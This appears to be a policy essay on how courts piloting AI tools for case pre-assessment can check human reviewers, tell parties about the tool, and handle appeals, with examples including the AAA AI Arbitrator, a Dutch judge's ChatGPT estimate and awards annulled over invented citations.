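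A draft can also be accurate but irrelevant. Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* describes a filing, probably written by a chatbot, in which a judge in Washington state found every statement of the law correct but none relevant to the case. A reviewer who checks sentences one by one could approve such a text.

It isn't clear whether the judges are testing the tool only on decided motions, as the court has said. A duty to edit a draft "before adopting" it only makes sense for undecided ones, unless the court was describing a later stage. The distinction affects what the pilot can show. If a judge already knows how a motion ended, the draft can't anchor the decision. If the cases are live, it can, and the court should be comparing decisions made with and without a draft. (Whether the parties know about the pilot is a separate problem.)

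No results seem to have appeared by early October 2026. LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reports that the court evaluates the tool every quarter and holds it to the standards of a law clerk, which are accurate research, sound analysis, neutral writing and reliable work. Those are reasonable standards for a draft, but none of them measures whether the draft changed the judge's decision. Riverside County is more cautious about which tasks it uses AI for. Seven of its attorneys use Learned Hand under a $10,000 agreement, mainly for research memos and not for tentative rulings. Its goals are vaguer, though, and the court has set no thresholds for expanding the tool's use.

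Clio, a large legal technology company, has since acquired the vendor, Learned Hand. Law360's *Legal AI Co. Clio Acquires Judiciary-Focused Learned Hand* reports that this is Clio's first move into the judiciary. A court in the middle of a pilot should check that its rights to the logs and test results survive such a sale. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Daniel Ho and Olivia Martin (2026) propose a secure test environment controlled by the judiciary, which would make courts less dependent on the vendor for evidence.

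### Deciding what the reviewer sees first

The most direct answer to Hochman's objection is to have judges form a view before they see the recommendation. Duane Morris' *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026) reports a similar proposal for law firms. In September 2026, after a lawyer's brief raised suspicions of unchecked AI use, Arun Subramanian, a federal judge in New York, suggested that firms consider having lawyers write the first draft without AI. He was concerned about training young lawyers, but the same concern applies to court staff. Someone who has never read a debt file unaided may not notice what the tool's version leaves out.

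However, this safeguard uses up most of the time the tool was meant to save, because the judge has to read the file first. It may also replace anchoring with confirmation bias, both of which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list among the errors that experiments have found in judges. A judge who has already written "dismiss, storm" may disregard a correct warning that the storm ended two hours before departure.

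The best compromise is probably a short note that the judge writes before the software shows a draft. In the flight case, the judge could read both sides' pleadings and write one line on the main dispute and the likely result. The court can then compare these notes with the final judgments. If judges often change their minds after seeing the draft, someone should check whether they had good reasons. Some judges will type anything to unlock the draft, so the court should also read a sample of the notes.

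For default judgments, the tool could show evidence without a verdict. The reviewer would see the highlighted payment on the card statement but not the word "Satisfied". The highlighting experiment mentioned earlier offers some support for this. Worledge and colleagues also cite studies in which people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation gave them evidence they could check.

Reviewers who see only quotes, without a recommendation, can still be misled because the tool chooses the quotes. If it leaves out an important page, that page is still missing from what they see. In the Los Angeles trial, the recommendations may also have prevented mistakes that quotes alone would not have. The trial compared the complete tool with no tool, so nobody knows how much of the benefit came from the quotes and how much from the recommendations. A court could find out by adding a group that sees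 only the quotes.

A false "Satisfied" is the error that harms an absent debtor, but hiding every "Satisfied" and showing only the warnings wouldn't prevent that harm for long. Reviewers would soon learn that no warning means "Satisfied", and would treat the missing warning as the decision.

A better design shows the evidence first, records the reviewer's answer, and only then reveals the tool's recommendation. The reviewer takes a second look only if the two disagree. This keeps the benefit of a second opinion and adds fairly little work, because the reviewer already has to enter an answer. However, nobody seems to have tested this design on debt cases, and it may save less time if reviewers search more widely when they have no recommendation to confirm.

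### Checking whether the checking still works

A good tool makes serious mistakes too rarely to keep reviewers alert. Suppose 4% of requests have a serious defect, as in the Los Angeles audit, and the tool misses one in ten of them. Then one request in 250 has a serious defect that the tool doesn't flag. At four minutes per request, a reviewer sees one such case in almost 17 hours of work, and if they miss it, they never find out.

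A court can test its reviewers by adding copies of closed files to the queue, each with a deliberately wrong recommendation, and counting how many they catch. The system must remove these copies after review so that they never lead to a real judgment. If reviewers catch 32 of 40, their true catch rate is probably between 65% and 90%. This estimate is precise enough to detect a collapse in that rate but not to rank individual reviewers. If the court did use it for ranking, reviewers would soon look for planted files instead of real defects. Reviewers should know that the court plants errors, but not when it does so.

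There is no direct evidence that planting errors keeps court staff alert. It could backfire if the errors are too obvious, because reviewers would learn to look for crude mistakes and miss realistic ones. The court should therefore base the planted errors on errors the tool has actually made.

A random full review measures how many real defects get through, which planted errors can't show. The court picks some requests at random, including ones that the tool and the reviewer both passed, and has a person check the whole file without seeing either answer. The Los Angeles audit, a one-off review of this kind, found serious defects that the court had missed. Reviewing 600 files a year would take 141 hours at the annotators' pace. If 24 of them had serious defects, the true rate would probably be between 3% and 6%.

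A sample check directly protects only the people whose files the court happens to select, which is one debtor in 50 if it checks 600 of 30,000 requests. The court should check the sample before the judge signs, so that it can at least stop the defective judgments it finds. If several files have similar defects, the court should search for others like them.

Second readers can protect more people. They should spend most of their time on files without a warning, because flagged files already get attention. If two people each miss a fifth of serious defects independently, only 4% get past both, but in practice their mistakes will overlap. The second reader adds very little if the same wrong recommendation misleads both, so the second reader shouldn't see the tool's answer or the first reader's. Even then, both will struggle with a document that is hard to read, as the disagreements among the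 students who labelled the Los Angeles files showed.

Override rates, meaning how often reviewers reject a recommendation, are easy to collect. They can warn of a problem but don't measure the quality of review, since judges may override a recommendation for poor reasons, as some did in bail cases. A court can use the tool's error rate to estimate how many overrides to expect. The Default Assistant got about 7% of its answers wrong in the trial. With seven requirements per file, 100 files contain 700 answers, of which about 49 would be wrong. A reviewer who agreed with all 700 would almost certainly have missed errors.

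The expected override rate depends on the version of the tool and the type of case, so the court has to reset it after every update. As the tool improves, fewer overrides will be justified, and a low rate will be a less useful warning because it could mean either that the tool is good or that the reviewer is inattentive. Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them will then be more informative. Setting a target for overrides would be a mistake, since reviewers would meet it by rejecting sound assessments.

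### What to do with the saved time

All these checks take staff hours. The table uses the Los Angeles figure of up to 30,000 requests a year and applies the 25.9% time saving from the student trial to both the court's pace and the annotators' pace.

| Way of working | Minutes per request | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| Court attorneys now | 4.0 | 2,000 |
| Court attorneys with a 25.9% saving | 3.0 | about 1,480 |
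| Students with the tool | 4.3 | about 2,130 |
| Annotators without a tool | 14.1 | 7,050 |
| Annotators with a 25.9% saving | 10.4 | about 5,220 |

At best, the tool would free about 520 hours a year. It may free none, because a tighter time limit could shrink the relative saving, as Worledge and colleagues point out. If people use all the time they have with or without the tool, any benefit has to come from accuracy alone. The last row shows that even with the full saving, the court would need more than two and a half times its current hours to review cases as thoroughly as the annotators did.

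Suppose the saving is real and the court keeps its staff. The tool would probably flag at least a third of requests, because the audit found technical errors alone in 32% of cases, and false alarms could bring the share to half. The court might then divide the hours like this:

| Use | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random full review without the tool | 600 files at 14.1 minutes | 141 |
| Planted errors, including preparation | 300 files at 18 minutes | 90 |
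| Second reading of files without a warning | 2,000 files at 4 minutes | 133 |
| Extra time for flagged files | 15,000 files at 37 seconds | 154 |
| Total | | 518 |

The court would then know how many defects it misses and whether its reviewers are still paying attention, neither of which it knows today. But the time available, thirty-seven seconds, is barely enough to open one more page.

It also leaves out the work that better review creates. If the court sent back every request with a technical error, about 9,600 debt buyers' requests would return with amended papers. Rereading them at three minutes each would take 480 hours, nearly all the time saved. To avoid this, the judges might decide to overlook some minor errors. They should decide that openly, because otherwise reviewers will do it for them by ignoring the warnings.

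Now suppose the court cuts posts instead. At about 2,000 hours per working year, it saves roughly a quarter of one attorney's post and loses every check in the table. It also loses the ability to manage without the tool, so although the right to stop the tool still exists, the court can hardly exercise it. If a new ruling makes a requirement check outdated and a judge switches it off, the remaining staff have less than three minutes per file to do by hand what used to take them four.

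Growth in filings could use up the time saved even if nobody cuts a post. A 35% increase in requests would bring a court with 2,000 hours back to three minutes per file. Self-represented people, excluding prisoners, filed 62% more cases in American federal courts in the 2025 fiscal year than in 2019, Law360 reports. AI is only one possible cause, and debt buyers may not follow the same pattern because they have lawyers and different reasons to sue. But a Washington judge told Law360 that people who used to file one or two motions can now file ten in 20 minutes, and debt buyers have access to the same technology.

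The court should therefore reserve hours for checking in its staffing plan before the tool goes live. If checking gets only the hours left over each week, the backlog will leave none. A daily cap on files works better than a minimum screen time, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. The court should lower the cap when files get longer and slow the intake of new requests when checks fall behind. Debt buyers would be worse off because they would wait longer for judgments, but they can recover interest for the delay more easily than a debtor can recover wages taken under a judgment the court should have refused.

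## Telling the parties and letting them answer

A court can compare a tool's output with the file, but often only the parties know what the file leaves out. A borrower, for example, knows whether she has already paid. To contest a decision that software helped to prepare, each side needs to be told that the court used a tool, see any facts the tool brought in, have a chance to correct its summary, receive the judge's own reasons, and have a way to appeal. The most developed procedure of this kind comes from a private arbitration service, and even there the parties never see the draft decision. These safeguards don't protect a defendant who doesn't respond, so in those cases the court has to do more itself.

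### What the passenger and the airline should see

Suppose a tool summarises the file on our late flight to Athens. In a useful notice, the court would tell both sides that software had read their pleadings and list its findings with page numbers: arrival four hours late, runway closed by a storm until five o'clock, no argument raised about a spare aircraft. The passenger could see within a minute that the storm actually ended at three and that the tool had missed her argument about the aircraft. If the notice said only "this court uses AI", she would have no findings to correct.

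The airline needs the same list, because the tool may have overlooked its weather report. The airline can't rely on the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, but ordinary procedural law gives both sides a right to be heard.

Businesses also have an advantage if courts do not disclose their AI tools. When an AI system will analyse a dispute, Lerner (2026), in *Arbitration*, advises the parties to write with "AI readability in mind", using clear headings, exhibits in a logical order and short position statements. An airline with thousands of suits can work out how a court's tool processes pleadings and adapt its own, while a passenger who sues once may not know that the court uses one.

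Both sides also need reasons they can argue with. "The system found no extraordinary circumstances" isn't a reason, because it doesn't explain why a storm that hit an earlier flight doesn't excuse this one.

### The Dutch judge who asked ChatGPT

In June 2024, a local judge at the Dutch court of Gelderland had to decide how much a homeowner had lost because a neighbour's roof extension shaded his solar panels. The judge estimated the damages partly with ChatGPT. According to *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter* (van Duin and Rietveld, 2025), he used it for the panels' average lifespan, the price of electricity and whether damaged insulation was still usable. Practice Source's *Dutch Judge's Use of ChatGPT Prompts Outrage, Disbelief in the Netherlands* quotes the ruling's estimate that panels from 2009 last 25 to 30 years.

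That range can make a large difference to the owner's loss. Suppose the shade cost him 200 euros a year from 2021. He loses 2,600 euros over 13 years if the panels last 25 years, and 3,600 euros over 18 years if they last 30. The owner might have had a warranty that settled how long the panels would last, and the neighbour might have known that they were already failing. The judge apparently didn't ask either of them about ChatGPT's figures.

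The judgment gave neither the version of ChatGPT nor the question the judge had typed, so nobody could repeat the exercise. ChatGPT couldn't search the web at the time, so there was no web page to cite as the source of the number either. A court spokesman said ChatGPT was one of several sources and not the deciding one, according to DutchNews' *Dutch judge uses ChatGPT to help reach a verdict* (2024). But the judgment didn't name the other sources, so the parties couldn't check his claim.

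Some Dutch commentators thought such a figure acceptable if the parties had been able to debate it. Van Duin and Rietveld disagree, because the judge would be asking the parties to comment on an essentially arbitrary amount with no traceable basis. They have a point, since a party who objects has to disprove a number that nobody has supported. Still, a party who hears the number can at least find the warranty. It is better to ask the parties before consulting a chatbot. Beekhof and de Kluiver, lawyers at a Dutch court, recommend in *AI en rechtspraak* (2026) that judges get missing facts from the parties by questioning them at the hearing or ordering them to produce documents.

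In the solar panel case, a dispute between neighbours, ChatGPT wasn't assessing the file, but a tool that reads only the file can cause the same problem. Beekhof and de Kluiver give the example of a buyer whose car developed faults soon after delivery and went to a garage several times. A language model may add that the buyer complained to the seller in time, because buyers in such disputes usually do, though neither party said so. Dutch judges may not add facts that aren't common knowledge. This mistake would hurt the seller, and it would be harder to notice than ChatGPT's lifespan estimate because it looks like part of the file.

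Beekhof and de Kluiver add that a tool's output can influence how a judge reads the file even if the judge doesn't rely on it in the judgment. Saying that the output wasn't used in the reasons therefore doesn't fully answer the objection that the parties couldn't respond to it.

### The dispute over disclosure

The two California courts testing Learned Hand refused to tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs know the tool is being tested on their cases. Both courts' disclosure rules cover only documents written entirely by generative AI, so a judge who rewrites one paragraph of a draft may not have to disclose the tool's use. The Los Angeles court says it tests the tool only on motions that have already been decided. If so, it has little to tell the parties, but that wouldn't justify silence about using the tool in live cases.

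Some judges oppose mandatory disclosure. Butler's *Reimagining justice* describes a webinar at which Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, said that it "creates a chilling effect" when judges need to try the technology to learn about it. She prefers judges to explain their use voluntarily. Amy Cyphert, a law professor at West Virginia University, also rejected mandatory rules.

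The Dutch case gives this argument some support. The judge who disclosed his use of ChatGPT drew heavy criticism, while a court spokesperson said that other judges may have used it earlier without saying so, according to CMS's *Dutch lower court uses GenAI in a ruling*. Other judges could easily conclude that saying nothing is safer. But people could examine the estimate only because he disclosed using ChatGPT.

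Courts don't usually tell the parties what a clerk's memo recommended, and opponents of disclosure can also point to this practice. Their argument is fair for a tool that helps with drafting but weaker for one that extracts facts, because the parties are best placed to notice its mistakes.

Braswell herself gives a good reason for disclosure. She warns that an AI tool asked about employment discrimination may draw more on articles from the employers' side, because larger firms publish more. She thinks this bias is harder to detect than an invented case. She asks her tools for contrary views, but a worker's lawyer who knew about the tool could supply them too.

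The worry that a duty to tell the parties would deter experiments applies mainly to judges who try out tools on their own. A court that has bought a tool and trained its staff has already decided to use it, so the duty is unlikely to deter it. Courts should therefore have to disclose any tool that evaluates the individual file. They needn't disclose a spell checker, or a tool like the one Braswell uses to look up procedural rules, which she has instructed to cite a rule with every answer.

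Disclosure will produce some pointless objections from parties who would have lost anyway, but the court can deal with most of them before judgment if it sends the list of extracted facts early. Van Duin and Rietveld also propose that judges document how they verified the output. They conclude that judges should do without generative AI for now if courts can't develop workable safeguards.

### How the AI Arbitrator lets parties correct the summary

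The American Arbitration Association launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes with two parties and no witnesses. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) put the limit in May at claims of up to $25,000. The association has since opened it to commercial cases. Its web page American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* and the National Law Review describe roughly these steps:

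1. Both parties agree to use the process. If either refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. The claimant uploads its arguments, exhibits and legal authorities, and the other side responds. The software describes each claim and exhibit, and the parties can edit the descriptions.
3. The association assigns a human arbitrator, to whom either party can object.
4. The software summarises the case, the positions and the key issues, and adds a timeline. The parties point out mistakes, and their comments go to the arbitrator.
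5. The arbitrator reviews the summaries and comments and settles the structure for the legal analysis.
6. The software analyses each issue, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis.
7. The software drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it, issues it and is responsible for it.

Courts could copy steps 2 and 4, in which the people who know the facts see the tool's version of them before anyone bases a legal argument on it. In our flight case, the passenger could correct the time of the storm and add the aircraft missing from the tool's version.

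The parties don't see the analysis in step 6 or the draft in step 7. If the analysis relies on the assumption that no airline can keep spare aircraft in Frankfurt, the passenger finds out only from the final award. The arbitrator also works from the software's version at every stage, so the risk of anchoring remains. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), parties who choose the process agree that the tool will make a "preliminary decision". This description seems more accurate than the one on the association's web page, which says that the tool doesn't decide cases on its own.

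There is little evidence yet on how well this works. The association claims that it cuts costs by 35% to 45% and resolves cases 20% to 25% faster. But it also told Bloomberg that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would be 40% to 50% faster. The AI Arbitrator hadn't issued its first award as of March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), so earlier figures can't come from completed cases.

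### Why a consumer may not choose freely

Mayer Brown (2025) quotes a speaker for the association as saying of the opt-in that "no one can force you to do it". That is plausible for two building firms that already have a dispute and can compare the options. But a consumer usually accepts a company's terms while buying something, long before any dispute.

Existing contracts that refer to the association's rules don't opt anyone into the AI process, but the National Law Review suggests lawyers consider whether new contracts should address it. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the association expects the tool to reach consumer disputes eventually. It isn't clear whether the association would then accept a clause in standard terms as consent.

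The company that writes the contract may also decide whether an appeal is available. The American Arbitration Association's revised consumer rules allow an appeal only if the arbitration agreement provides for one, according to Sidley's *AAA Revises Consumer and Employment Workplace Arbitration Rules* (2025). A consumer could therefore agree to the AI process and give up an appeal by accepting the same contract.

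*LaPaglia v. Valve* shows how hard it can be to challenge suspected AI use after a decision. John LaPaglia, a consumer, lost an arbitration against Valve, which runs the game shop Steam, and asked a federal court in California to set the award aside. He claimed that the arbitrator had left the decision to ChatGPT, and based this partly on the timing. According to International Arbitration, the last brief arrived on 23 December 2024 and the 29-page award followed on 7 January, when the arbitrator was allegedly due to leave for the Galápagos. In December 2025 the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, partly because the sum in dispute was below the required $75,000, an amount few consumer claims come near. The court didn't decide whether the arbitrator had used AI.

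Consumers should therefore be asked to consent to an AI process only after the dispute has begun and they have seen how the process works. Refusing must not cost more or lead to a much longer wait, or they will have no real choice. The same should apply if a court ever offers consumers a faster track with an AI recommendation.

### When nobody is there to correct the tool

These safeguards depend on someone reading the notice. A debtor who has moved house, or who leaves court letters unopened, won't correct a wrong payment date.

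A Georgia divorce case shows how hard it can be for an absent party to reopen a judgment. The husband had notified his wife through a published notice, and the court gave its final judgment in July 2022. She later asked the court to reopen the case, saying that he hadn't made a reasonable effort to find her after she moved to Texas. Akron Legal News (2025) reports that the order refusing her request relied on two invented cases and that her husband's lawyer had apparently drafted it. The Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order in June 2025, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reported. By then almost three years had passed since the judgment, longer than most people would fight over a credit card debt, and she had won only a new hearing on whether to reopen the case.

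Notice can even backfire in default cases, because a debtor who reads that software will check the claim may think there's no need to answer. The letter should say plainly that the software checks only the debt buyer's papers, and that the debtor has to tell the court about anything missing from them.

The court should also send a one-page list with the judgment, showing the address it used, the last payment, the balance, the pages that prove them, and how to reopen the case. If the list shows an address the debtor left in 2021, she can immediately see a mistake she might otherwise have to find in a 55-page file. But a list sent only to the old address won't reach her, so she should get it again when the debt buyer tries to collect.

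Courts should be careful not to let the tool help only the side that is present. If the tool's warning shows that sworn evidence is missing and the court invites the debt buyer to supply it, the buyer gets a second chance to support its claim, while the debtor may not know about the buyer's first attempt. The court should keep the original papers and the warning in the file so that the debtor can later compare them with the corrected version. A reviewer also needs to look for arguments the debtor would have made, such as the age of the debt, before the court invites any corrections.

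### What an appeal court can examine

No published appeal seems to have depended on a court's own pre-assessment tool in a consumer case. The closest cases, such as *FJL v TGO* in South Africa, concern invented authorities. The clearest is *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, in which a clinic claimed 1.225 million Canadian dollars from a health authority and the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that every legal source in his award was fictitious: an article, three court decisions and an arbitral award.

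The arbitrator said that he wrote the award himself before asking a legal AI tool for more authorities, which he didn't check. In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court found it more likely than not that he had delegated his decision, and annulled the award. The court didn't require expert evidence of AI use. If his account was true, a record of the order in which he worked might have helped him.

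The Quebec court said it wouldn't annul every award with a false reference. It would look at how serious the failing was and how it affected the award, so a well-reasoned decision could stand if the AI use was minor. James Mixon, an attorney at California's Court of Appeal, argues for a stricter rule in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* (2026). He says a decision resting on invented authorities should always be reversed, because nobody can properly review it.

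Automatic reversal would be simple, but it could reward carelessness. AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap* describes a California dispute over a dog in which the losing party's own lawyer drafted the court's order, which repeated invented citations that nobody had checked. The losing party didn't object until the appeal. Under Mixon's rule, he would get a new decision because of citations his own lawyer had put in the order. A passenger who deserves 400 euros might also have to start again because the judge cited a false case on a point nobody disputed. Quebec's approach seems better for consumer cases, as long as the appeal court sets the judgment aside when it can't tell whether the judge really decided the case.

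Anyone can look up an invented citation, so the losing side can discover the error. A tool that checks its quotes would prevent such errors, but it could still leave out the page that would have changed the result, and the judgment would look sound. To find such an omission, an appeal court needs more than the judgment and the original file.

The log should therefore contain the instructions to the tool, the exact output the judge saw, the passages it discarded, the parties' corrections, and the time of each step. Running the tool again isn't enough, because a language model may answer differently and the vendor may have withdrawn the old version. The times are important because courts in South Africa and Colombia cared whether the decision-maker had formed a view before getting help. A court could divide the material like this:

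| Material | Parties see it before judgment | Appeal court can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the file, with page numbers | yes | yes |
| Facts from outside the file, with their source | yes | yes |
| Requirement checks | yes | yes |
| Recommended result, if the judge sees it before forming a view | yes | yes |
| Draft reasons | no | if there are signs that the judge didn't decide |
| The judge's own notes and changes | no | only the times |

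The recommended result is the most debatable entry, because a court could treat it as part of the judge's secret deliberations, like a clerk's memo. But the Quebec court cited the secrecy of deliberations as a reason arbitrators must not hand the drafting of an award to others, including AI tools. It would be odd to use the same principle to hide the recommendation from the parties, especially if the vendor's staff can read it. Beekhof and de Kluiver also note that Dutch law lets the parties respond to all information that reaches the judge, which arguably includes a recommendation.

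Showing the parties the list of extracted facts creates a risk that a court will later tell a consumer she is too late to correct it. English arbitration law, for example, can bar objections that a party could have discovered earlier with reasonable diligence. A passenger without a lawyer who didn't answer a list of extracted facts shouldn't lose the right to challenge them on appeal.

For many small claims, there is no ordinary appeal. In Germany, a passenger who loses a claim for 400 euros normally needs the local court's permission to appeal. She can still complain to the same court that it denied her the right to be heard, but only within two weeks of learning of the breach. If nobody tells her that the court used an AI tool, she may never learn of the breach.

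### Who answers for an error

A judge who adopts a tool's mistake is responsible for the judgment, just as with a clerk's mistake. In practice, a court corrects the judgment, but the judge does not pay for it. In 2025, after a letter from a senator, two American federal judges admitted that AI use had led to faulty rulings. The Washington Times (2025) reports that one of them had earlier called the problems "clerical errors", and that the other said a law student had used ChatGPT for research. Neither explanation helps the parties much, because they need a quick way to get the ruling corrected.

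Others should answer for the parts they control. If reviewers have only four minutes per file, the court's managers share the blame for what reviewers miss. If the vendor knew that its tool misread scanned dates and didn't tell the court, the contract should make it pay for re-examining the affected files. The party that sued should also answer for a false fact in its own papers. In the dog dispute, the appeal court fined a lawyer $5,000 for repeatedly citing invented cases, according to Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026).

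When a court finds an error in its tool, it should also notify other people the error may have affected, a duty that a clerk's single slip usually doesn't create. Suppose one debtor proves that the tool misread a debt buyer's standard form. The court can search its logs and may find 300 other judgments based on the same form. It should write to all 300 debtors, including those whose time to appeal has run out, and lawmakers should allow it to reopen those cases. Otherwise, one debtor gets her money back while the others keep paying because of a mistake the court knows about.
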